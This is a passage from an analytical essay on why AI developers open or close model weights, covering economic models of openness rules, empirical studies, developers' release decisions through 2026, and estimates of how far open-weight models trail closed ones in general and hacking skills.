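Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. When k is low, the incumbent would have to close its model almost completely to keep the customer, and would lose too much current income by doing so. Once k passes 0.192, keeping the customer is worth the lost income, and openness drops suddenly from 1.5 to 0.32. Stronger learning then ties the customer more closely to the incumbent's model, so the incumbent can raise openness slightly, to 0.42. At k = 0.237, the know-how from heavy use becomes valuable enough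 to justify the low fee, and openness jumps to 1.14 and keeps rising.

With other numbers, one or two of the strategies may never be the best. More generally, an observer can't judge a developer's prospects from its openness alone. A very open developer may have given up on keeping its customers, or it may have tied them so closely to its model that it can be very open without losing them. The fee helps to distinguish these two cases.

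### The openness trap

Xu and colleagues model a government rule that requires the incumbent to be fully open in the first period. They measure welfare as the profits of both developers and the app maker plus the benefit to users. The rule changes nothing if the incumbent would have chosen Harvest, because it would already be fully open. An incumbent that would have chosen Defend keeps the same high fee but makes adaptation cheaper, which raises welfare from 58 to 154 in the example with k = 0.21.

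The rule can backfire when the incumbent would otherwise have chosen Dominate. Such a developer charges little in the first period only because it expects to keep the customer. Full openness makes switching so easy that the developer can no longer expect this, so it raises its first-period fee to 2.5. At k = 0.26, first-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13, even though the model is slightly more open. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, when the app maker moves to a model that is cheaper to adapt. The paper calls this net loss of 4.6 an openness trap.

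At k = 0.25, the incumbent would also have chosen Dominate, but the same rule raises welfare by 8.8. The incumbent was less open to begin with, so the second-period gain from full openness is larger. In this example, the trap takes up about 4% of the theory's range, from about k = 0.257 to the end of the range at 0.267, where the incumbent could keep the customer even at full openness.

The trap also disappears easily. Xu and colleagues let some of the app maker's know-how carry over to the entrant's model, at a rate set by a second learning coefficient. In the same example, no value of k produces a trap once that coefficient exceeds about 0.005, less than a fiftieth the strength of the learning that creates the trap. Real know-how probably carries over better than that. The coding tool Cursor, one of the paper's examples, combines models from several developers, so its staff must be used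 to moving work between them.

The trap also disappears from the example if what the incumbent publishes is at most two-thirds as useful for adapting the entrant's model as for adapting the incumbent's own. In a similar example with a high fee of 2.25, adding computing costs of 0.25 per unit of use, a twentieth of the app maker's revenue, turns the loss at k = 0.26 into a gain.

A cost of entering the market can have opposite effects depending on its size. If it is small, the trap gets slightly larger, because the rule brings in an entrant and society bears an entry cost it would otherwise have avoided. If it is moderate, an incumbent may restrict openness to keep the entrant out and then charge the high fee in the second period. In the paper's example, a rule that stops this raises welfare even after subtracting the entry cost.

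The trap therefore implies that a developer that has to publish more may charge more. It is weak evidence that openness rules do harm in practice, because nobody knows how large k is. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring k experimentally by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then setting them new tasks on that model or a rival's and comparing the costs.

### Subsidies and shared ownership

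The same pricing response can cause a subsidy to raise what the app maker pays and reduce openness. Suppose the low fee is 0.8, k is 0.183 and the government pays the app maker 0.5 for each unit of use. The incumbent would charge 0.8 without the subsidy, but the extra use makes the high fee more attractive, so it charges 2.5. The app maker then pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8, and openness falls from 0.62 to 0.38. The subsidy has this effect only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187. With weaker learning, it can instead move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, which benefits both developers, the app maker and users before counting the cost to taxpayers. In both cases the government is subsidizing the use of models, not the training of an open one.

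If one company owns both the incumbent and the app maker, it chooses full openness. It earns the app's profit whichever model the app runs on, so it has no reason to make switching difficult. This fits the complements argument that a company that makes its money from an app can gain from openness that would make a separate model seller lose its customer.

### How developers respond to a legal definition of openness

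Real laws are more likely to reward a certain degree of openness than to require full openness. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a developer that pays a penalty p if its openness is below a legal threshold t. The developer's model has performance α₀, which a specialist firm can improve to α₁. The two firms bargain over how to share the revenue, which also equals α₁.

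For a given bargain, the developer prefers a fully closed model to one that just meets the threshold if

p < t(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − hα₁)

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model. Per unit of performance, ε is the gain in reputation from an open model and h is the cost of hosting. The bracket is the developer's net cost of full openness, which is the lost revenue plus the work of documenting and releasing the model, minus the gain in reputation and the savings on hosting. If regulators double the threshold, they have to double the penalty to get compliance on the same terms.

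A developer can open its model just enough to meet the openness threshold, keep it closed and pay the penalty, or withdraw it from the market if both the threshold and the penalty are too high. In this theory, paying the penalty is pure waste because it leaves the developer poorer without making the model more open.

The best openness rule depends on how good the model is. A weak model gains a great deal from a specialist's improvements, and a moderate rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off than no rule would. With a strong model, a rule can at most move money from the developer to the specialist, and the developer has more revenue to protect, so it takes a larger penalty to get it to open the model. A single threshold and penalty could therefore lead developers to open weaker models, while developers of the best models keep them closed and pay the penalty.

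Qiu and colleagues also find that, without any rule, developers generally keep better models more closed. This differs from the similar catch-up claim because their theory has only one developer, so "better" means better in absolute terms, not better than a rival. Taken literally, the theory predicts that openness should fade as all models improve. But Moonshot published Kimi K3, which is far more capable than the closed models of 2023.

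### Evidence from released models

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) examines how open release relates to a model's quality and to its lead over the best open model available at the time. Habibi measured both using the MMLU scores of 86 language models released before 2025. MMLU is a general-knowledge test marked out of 100. Each additional 10 points of lead was associated with a probability of open release that was 10 to 11 percentage points lower. After accounting for the lead, the score itself made no visible difference. This supports the idea that developers respond to their position relative to others rather than simply closing good models.

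But Habibi measured leads over open models, not over the whole field. A company can be well ahead of every open model and still trail OpenAI. By Habibi's measure, such a company has a lead that should tempt it to keep its models closed, but under the catch-up view, it is still behind and should publish them. A few companies, mainly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also made most of the best closed models in his data, so the pattern could partly reflect how they earn money. He did allow for average differences between for-profit developers and others, and between large technology companies and the rest.

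Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish a model than other for-profit developers with a similar lead. Habibi's explanation is that openness pays best for companies that own some, but not nearly all, of the products that could use the model. A company with few such products would rather sell access, and one that owned nearly all of them would need little help from outsiders. A company in between has enough products to benefit when outsiders improve the model, but not enough staff to make all the improvements itself. Habibi found that language-model researchers became more active on GitHub, a site for sharing code, after Meta released LLaMA, which suggests that outsiders do respond to such releases. He was cautious about the cause because much else was happening in AI at the time.

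Jamison and Yu (2026), economists at the University of Florida, tried to estimate what developers gain from that response in *Competing for the Future of AI*. They examined 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its licence and what its developer disclosed about training data, and counted how many new models other people built on it each month.

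In their theory, openness attracts users, and the developer learns from them how to improve its next model. They estimate that a hundred more downstream developers are associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost, so developers must be opening their models mainly to improve later ones. They found a clear short-term gain for only one of the four main developers, Qwen. Their theory differs from Xu and colleagues', in which the app maker does the learning and the AI model stays the same.

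The "less than half" figure is fragile. Jamison and Yu had no data on what openness costs, so they inferred the cost from developers' choices. That inference assumed each adopter was worth 2.5 units to the developer, but their next step estimated the value at 0.03. They tried repeating the procedure until the two numbers agreed, but it did not converge. Their results are consistent with developers investing in the future, but don't show how much of the cost that investment explains.

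Jamison and Yu's estimates of adoption rely on fewer assumptions. Greater openness was associated with more adoption for a typical model, but this association weakened as quality rose and disappeared at a quality score of about 0.43. The median score was 0.17 and the highest was 0.575, so for a few of the best models greater openness was associated with less adoption. Jamison and Yu suggest that openness is less useful for strong models because most people can't run models that large themselves. If so, openness could decline near the frontier even if developers weren't trying to protect their income.

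Jamison and Yu also included an extra cost of openness for models near the frontier, which is close to the catch-up claim. They estimated this cost at near zero but do not take that as evidence against it, because their data could not separate it from the weaker effect of openness on adoption. Every model in the sample had published weights, so the study compares more open releases with less open ones. It cannot show why a developer would start or stop publishing weights.

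### What a theory of catching up would need

Xu and colleagues' theory does not show that trailing developers open their models and leading ones close them, because it assumes that the two AI models are equally capable before anyone adapts them. The incumbent is simply the developer that arrives first. The entrant chooses full openness, but so does the incumbent in the second period, for the same reason.

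Adding a quality lead to their theory could even make the incumbent more open. In the example with k = 0.21, the incumbent cut openness to 0.36 to keep its customer. Suppose its AI model were so much better than the entrant's that the same spending on adaptation went 1.6 times as far in the second period. The app maker would then stay if 1.6(1 + kQ₁) were at least 1 + η₁. At the high fee and full openness, these values are 2.65 and 2.5, so the incumbent could keep its customer without limiting openness.

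The earlier price example gave the opposite answer, that a leader loses its margin by publishing. The results differ because the price example assumes other companies sell the published model at cost, while Xu and colleagues leave out other hosts and customers who run the model themselves. In their analysis, the incumbent therefore collects its fee however much it has published. That is reasonable for a developer deciding how much documentation to provide with a paid service, but not for the decision to publish weights, where the lost margin is the leader's main concern. Kimi K3 fell between the two cases, since other hosts sold it but mostly matched Moonshot's price at first.

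A theory that could test the catch-up claim would need at least two developers whose models differ in quality and can overtake each other. Each would decide whether to publish its weights, knowing that other hosts could then sell the model and rivals could build on it. Each would also have to fund its next model from what it earned or raised, so that the theory could account for developers that stop because they run out of money. The theory would have to represent each benefit of publishing separately, because catching up would weaken some benefits more than others.

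The evidence would have to cover both open and closed models and follow the same developer as its position changed. Comparing different developers at one moment cannot separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of having chips, advertising or cloud services to sell. A change in what a developer published as its models went from trailing to leading would be much stronger evidence, provided its other businesses and supply of computing power stayed much the same.

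## What companies did as they gained or lost ground

If the catch-up view is right, developers will publish the weights of their best models while they trail and stop once they lead. The table lists the main decisions of nine developers. "Standing" compares each developer's models with the best public models of the time. A dash means the developer had no better model on the market.

| Developer, date | Standing | Released | Withheld | Reason given | What followed |
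|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2020 | Leading | Paid access to GPT-3 | GPT-3's weights | Income for research, running costs, misuse | No open language model until 2025 |
| Mistral, February 2024 | Second to OpenAI in its own tests | Paid access to Mistral Large | Its weights | Income for research | An open flagship in December 2025 |
| Meta, July 2024 | Level with the leaders in its own tests | Llama 3.1 405B | – | Selling models is not its business | Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025 |
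| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Close to OpenAI | R1, MIT licence | – | Openness as culture | MIT licence ever since |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | At or near the top | gpt-oss | Its best models | An American base for open AI | GPT-5, closed, two days later |
| xAI, August 2025 | Near the top | Grok 2.5, a year old | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | It opens old versions once new ones are ready | Best model still closed in July 2026 |
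| Meta, April 2026 | Fourth | Muse Spark in its own app | Its weights | None reported | Promise of open weights in August |
| Alibaba, mid-2026 | First in China | Paid access to Qwen3.7-Max | Its weights | None reported | Opened its next flagship |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Behind Anthropic and OpenAI | Kimi K3, revenue gate | – | Reputation and outside help (given for K2) | Published K3.1 Pro too |
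| Alibaba, August 2026 | Among the best, by its own account | Qwen3.8-Max | – | None reported | Closed its next flagship |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | Level with Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3, after a delay | – | Safety testing (for the delay) | Testers got past its safeguards |
| Meta, October 2026 | Close to the top | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder | Security and performance | Too recent |
| Mistral, October 2026 | Behind Kimi K3 | Large 4 | – | To challenge Chinese open models | Too recent |
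| Moonshot, November 2026 | Second or fourth at launch | Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | None reported | Too recent |
| Alibaba, November 2026 | Mixed | Paid access to Qwen4-Max | Its weights | None reported | Smaller open versions promised |
| Amazon, December 2026 | Well behind | Ergo | Not known | An American alternative to Chinese models | Too recent |

No developer in the table released the weights of its best model while it was clearly ahead, which fits the claim. But Meta, Alibaba and Mistral all withheld the weights of flagship models while they were behind, so being behind does not reliably lead a company to release them.

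### Meta closed its best model before it had caught up

Meta is the most useful case because it has gone back and forth while its revenue still came mainly from advertising. In July 2024, it published Llama 3.1 405B, which did about as well as the best closed models in Meta's own tests. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

Llama 4 did badly in 2025. Meta published two versions but never released the largest, Behemoth, and critics alleged that the training data contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang Meta's chief AI officer.

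Wang's group launched Muse Spark in April 2026. The Decoder called it Meta's first model without open weights and said independent tests showed Meta narrowing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor FlowVideo, reported that Muse Spark ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis' index, behind one model from each of those companies. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a Meta executive conceded Muse Spark was less capable than its rivals in some areas.

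Meta was therefore still behind when it closed its model, which counts against the simple form of the claim. Muse Spark may have led in some areas that mattered, but its leads were narrow and Meta was hardly charging for access. In Meta's tests, it scored 42.8% on a set of hard health questions, compared with 40.1% for GPT-5.4, and it was about one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on a web research test. Outside Meta's own app and website, only selected partners could use the model, through a private preview that Fortune (2026) described as more restrictive than rivals' paid services.

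Meta closed its model as it gained ground, and it may have expected to gain more. Its decision is still consistent with a looser version of the claim, that companies close their models when they expect to catch up. But almost any decision could fit this version, since a company can expect to catch up from nearly any position.

Meta did not present the closure as permanent. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model, under Apache 2.0 and said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it had released. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune,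 2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gave a more commercial explanation: running costs had surged and businesses wanted control of their models.

Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would be released within a few weeks, but they took about two months. In the meantime, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open that model, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offers through a paid service and a coding product. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the model promised in August. By then it was no longer Meta's best model,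 as it had been when Zuckerberg made the promise.

These two October decisions fit the catch-up view much better than the one in April. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) ranked Muse Wonder behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meta kept that model closed and released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Lambert placed behind the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Muse Spark Open was still the strongest American open-weight model by some margin.

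The new licence is stricter than Llama's about which companies need a separate agreement. Llama's required one only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, while the Muse licence requires one from any company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business. Lambert adds that products must display "Built with Muse", that users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and that these terms extend to the model's outputs. He doubts that Meta will pursue any but the worst violations.

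Meta also has more to lose by publishing its models than it did in 2024, because it now sells access to Muse Wonder as well as using it to improve its apps. Under the complements argument, Meta would lose interest in publishing its best model if it started selling models, and in October it did keep its best one closed. But Meta had little model business at the time of the April closure, so existing income cannot explain that decision, although planned income might.

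### Alibaba opened one flagship between closed ones

Alibaba has released the weights of most of its Qwen models since 2023, but it has usually kept the largest ones, sold under the name Max, closed. It probably began reserving its best models for paying customers before it had caught up with any competitor. AI Central dates the policy to September 2025, calling Qwen3-Max Alibaba's first major model to launch without open weights, but Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* describes the earlier Max series as closed too.

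In spring 2026, Alibaba launched three closed models within three days and said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Its next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, ranked first among Chinese models, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, and Alibaba kept it closed too. Around the time Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Alibaba said it would open its next flagship. It published Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, but returned to a closed flagship with Qwen4-Max on 16 November.

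This seems to fit the catch-up view, with Chinese rivals in place of American ones. Alibaba stayed closed while it led at home, opened after a competitor won attention with a large open model, and closed again when it had something better. But Alibaba opened only once in this sequence, and it could have published Qwen3.8-Max to attract customers to its cloud, or because K3 had already reduced what a closed model of that quality could earn.

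Qwen4-Max does not have an obvious lead either. Alibaba claimed coding scores near the top, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, Stan (2026) found more mixed results in the company's own charts. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, just above Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, while Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

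Alibaba's price does not suggest a lead either. The company charges $4.50 per million output tokens, less than half of what Moonshot charges for K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. If customers thought Alibaba's model was clearly better, it could presumably charge more. Alibaba may be keeping prices low to win users, but in that case it is closing its model before it has a lead to protect, much as Meta did in April.

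Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that smaller versions would be available soon. If Alibaba publishes them, its policy will be much the same as in 2025, and Qwen3.8-Max will look like an exception.

### Moonshot kept publishing as it gained ground

Moonshot's record is harder to explain with the catch-up view. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that the company passed that mark in early March, and that some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computers. Moonshot published K3 four months later and K3.1 Pro in November, although each was closer to the frontier than its predecessor.

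K3.1 Pro came very close to the frontier. At its October launch, it scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis' index. Willison found only Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it and wrote that no model bound for open release had scored so high relative to the frontier before. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, ranked it fourth on the same index. Either way, it had overtaken the best models of some very rich companies, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule.

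Even so, Moonshot did not have a clear lead. In its own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1 on a test of scientific computing, against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3 and at half the price of Opus 5.5. The model also fell further behind Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' harder index. Moonshot has therefore shown that it will publish a model that is nearly level with its rivals, but it has not yet had to decide whether to publish one that customers would pay extra for because it was the best.

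Moonshot's terms became stricter as its models improved, and K3's licence included a revenue gate set at $20 million. Interconnected, a technology blog, called that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot also offered K3 only through its own apps and service for the first 11 days, and did the same with K3.1 Pro for 12 days. Neither step stops people from downloading the models, but both could bring Moonshot some of the money that a fully permissive release would give up.

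Z.ai tightened its terms in a similar way. It released GLM-4.5 under the plain MIT licence in July 2025, then required very large hosts of GLM-5.3 to pass a security review. GLM-5.3 effectively tied with K3 on the index, but Z.ai wrote in the model card that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected. The stricter terms may therefore have had more to do with the model's abilities than with its ranking.

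DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a custom licence that listed forbidden uses. A month later, it released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such list. It has kept those terms while falling from OpenAI's best-known challenger to well behind Moonshot. This is some evidence that Liang Wenfeng's commitment to openness does not depend on DeepSeek's rank, though he has never had a lead to protect.

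### Developers near the top gave away older or weaker models

OpenAI's history is the best support for the claim. In February 2019, it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 as a paid service. OpenAI said that selling access would fund its research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept control. These reasons were plausible, and OpenAI was also well ahead of its competitors.

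OpenAI went more than five years without publishing an open-weight language model. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, chief executive Sam Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness, but that changing this was not its top priority. OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. In the company's own tests, the larger version performed about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 without open weights.

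Competition from DeepSeek thus seems to have persuaded OpenAI to release open weights, but not those of its best models. OpenAI's caution about security was probably also real. Altman delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, and before the release OpenAI trained the model to be better at biology and hacking to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the level of risk its own rules classify as high.

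xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a policy of delay. Musk said in February 2025 that it would publish each version once the next was mature. It released Grok 2.5 that August, about a year after the model first appeared and a month after xAI launched Grok 4. The licence barred people from using it to train other companies' large models. Musk promised Grok 3 for about six months later. A policy like this costs a developer very little, whatever its rank.

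Mistral has moved both away from open weights and back toward them. The French company became known for small models under Apache 2.0, but it kept Mistral Large closed in February 2024, when Mistral's own tests ranked the model second only to GPT-4 among those on sale to developers. It said it needed commercial income to pay for research. As the leaders pulled away, Mistral returned to open flagships, with Large 3 in December 2025 and Large 4 in October 2026. Large 4 scored 38 on the index, according to Lambert, when K3 scored 44. Mistral never led, but it kept its flagship closed when it ranked highest and returned to open releases after losing ground, so its rank does seem to have influenced its decisions.

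Amazon joined the developers of open-weight models on 1 December 2026 by releasing Ergo. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon had little to lose from giving away a model this far behind. Amazon also rents out computers and designs its own AI chips, so it would have reason to want cheap models even if Ergo were better.

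### Leadership, security, law and other income

Wang's arrival may have made it easier for Meta to switch to a closed model in April 2026 without being the reason for the switch. Wang, a new executive, had built a new group from scratch, and its first model was closed. But he was still in charge when Meta published Muse Spark Open, and Zuckerberg ran the company throughout. Zuckerberg had already written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open.

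Security is harder to separate from rank, because a company's newest model is usually both its most competitive and its most dangerous. In a statement to Bloomberg, Wang gave "security and performance" as the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model received extra safety training because its weights would be public. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on the index by about one point.

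In October 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored nearly the same on a test of office work, with 1,857 and 1,846 points, but Meta kept its model closed while Moonshot published its model's weights. If the reason for staying closed was that a certain level of capability made release too dangerous, both companies should have kept their models closed, unless they judged the danger differently. They may well have, since Meta faces American regulators and courts more directly.

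Alibaba and Moonshot are both Chinese companies, so country does not explain why Moonshot published its model's weights and Alibaba did not. Alibaba says it left out training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot took a similar step with K3.1 Pro, so concern about hacking does not by itself explain Alibaba's decision either. Moonshot's precaution had limited effect. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' combined hacking index, up from 41% for K3.

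A more obvious difference between the two companies is that Alibaba also owns a large cloud business and a chip unit, which has filed for a stock-market listing in Hong Kong. Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, adds that Alibaba aims to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Alibaba can serve many customers itself, while Moonshot has had to turn customers away. This fits the prediction that developers short of computing power will be more willing to publish.

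Alibaba also shows that the complements argument can work in reverse. A cloud company gains from cheap models, but it can also gain from a good model available only on its own cloud. Alibaba seems to do both, offering free smaller models that attract developers and a closed flagship for those who want more. We therefore can't predict whether a company will publish its best model just from knowing that it has income from other business.

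The cost of training gives companies a reason to seek income, as OpenAI and Mistral both said when they closed models. Yet Moonshot and DeepSeek spend far more than they did two years ago and still publish expensive models. Cost leads a company to close its models only if it expects to earn more that way than it would lose in users, hosting fees and investors' interest.

Legal risk probably affects the details of a release more than the decision to open a model. Kitson notes that the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act does not cover models that pose systemic risks, whatever their licence, so the law gives developers the least reason to open frontier models. Meta's custom licence might not qualify for the exemption even if the model were weaker. In 2024, Meta responded to European rules by releasing the Llama 3.2 models that process images under a licence that did not cover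 people or companies based in the European Union, instead of closing the models to everyone.

### No clear leader has yet published its best model

Since companies began selling large language models, no developer with a clear lead has published the weights of its best model. DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.1 405B came close to the leading models, and K3.1 Pro overtook several of them, but none of the three was clearly the best available.

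The rule did not hold before there was a market to protect. Google published BERT in 2018, when it was the best model for many language tasks. In 2021, its sister company DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any rival. Neither company depended on selling access to these models. So a lead alone does not make a company keep its model private, and the catch-up view is more convincing about leads that earn money.

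The recent record also offers limited evidence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the lead for nearly all of this period. All three sell access to their models. Their choices could reflect their business, their views on security or their lead, and three companies are too few to show which mattered most. No company that became known for open weights has yet clearly led.

A developer that is behind does not always release its model weights. Meta's switch to a closed model in April 2026 is enough to show this, and Mistral Large and the closed Qwen flagships are further evidence. The record better fits a narrower claim, that a trailing company releases its weights only if it needs users, attention or other firms' computers more than the money it could earn from a closed model. Meta and Alibaba already had billions of customers between them, whereas Moonshot had too few chips to serve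 its customers.

Even that version would be seriously weakened if a company that depends on its models for income, and can serve its own customers, published the best model available under a permissive licence. OpenAI or Anthropic could do this now with its current best model. Releasing it a year later would not count, because it would probably no longer be the best. If Moonshot published such a model but charged hosts for the right to sell it, the release would be harder to interpret, because the company could still collect much of the income while giving away the weights.

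## How far open models trail and what lets them catch up

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model trails by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test and counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes this lag as gap = D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score.

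*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this rule on 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. The lag had been 95 days for K3 and 130 for DeepSeek's R1, but only 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

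The lag keeps growing after the release. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open model had replaced it. Averages over time are therefore longer than lags at release. If a new open leader appeared every four months, each two months behind on its first day, the average lag would be four months.

A lag is also measured against closed models that open ones have already matched, so it doesn't show when an open model will match today's best. The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large. In June 2026, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index, the same as GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5, which had just come out, scored 60.

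### Why a gap of eight points became four months

The most quoted figure comes from Epoch AI, which compared the best open and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On its general index, open models trailed by an average of 8 points and four months. Those numbers seem inconsistent, because the best closed score had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points should take nearly seven months.

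Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. Every score is uncertain, because another set of tests would have given a slightly different one. To account for this, Epoch AI redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates the scores. An open model has "plausibly caught up" with a closed one if it beats it in at least 5% of these draws. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

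Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, shows how much depends on this choice. These are Epoch AI's scores:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

By score alone, K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so on 28 May it was a little over six months behind. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were only about two points ahead of K2.6 and could easily count as level with it under the 5% rule. If Opus 4.6 was the first clearly better model, the lag that day was under four months.

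That leaves a difference of about a month between the six-month and seven-month figures. Closed models improve in jumps, and Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's score by 1.9 points in a single day. Dividing the whole gap by a yearly rate counts those points as about a month and a half of lag, although closed models gained them all at once.

Four months is therefore closer to a lower limit than to a best guess. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and 7 points.

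### Estimates for particular skills

How far open models trail depends on the skill. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a first estimate in July 2026, and CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Epoch AI also tested how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

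| Estimate | Skill | Open model | Level with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.5 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | Trend | Trend | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | Several | Several | About 7 |
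| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, a lag of four months. On a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such tests and because a model can stall there for lack of either hacking skill or persistence. In 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

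AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, so the cost of a run varied. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model, cost $1.19. An attacker or defender on a fixed budget could therefore run the open models for longer, and might find that they trail by less than AISI measured.

Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months looks worse for open models than AISI's, but part of the difference comes from how old the model was when Epoch AI counted. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, just below the 162 of GPT-5.5, which came out in April. GLM-5.3 was between four and five months behind when Z.ai published it in late August, but Epoch AI didn't count until October, which made the lag longer. Some of the scores also come from only a few tests. AISI has since found that the gap has "broadly held".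 Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a model whose weights came out in November matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks.

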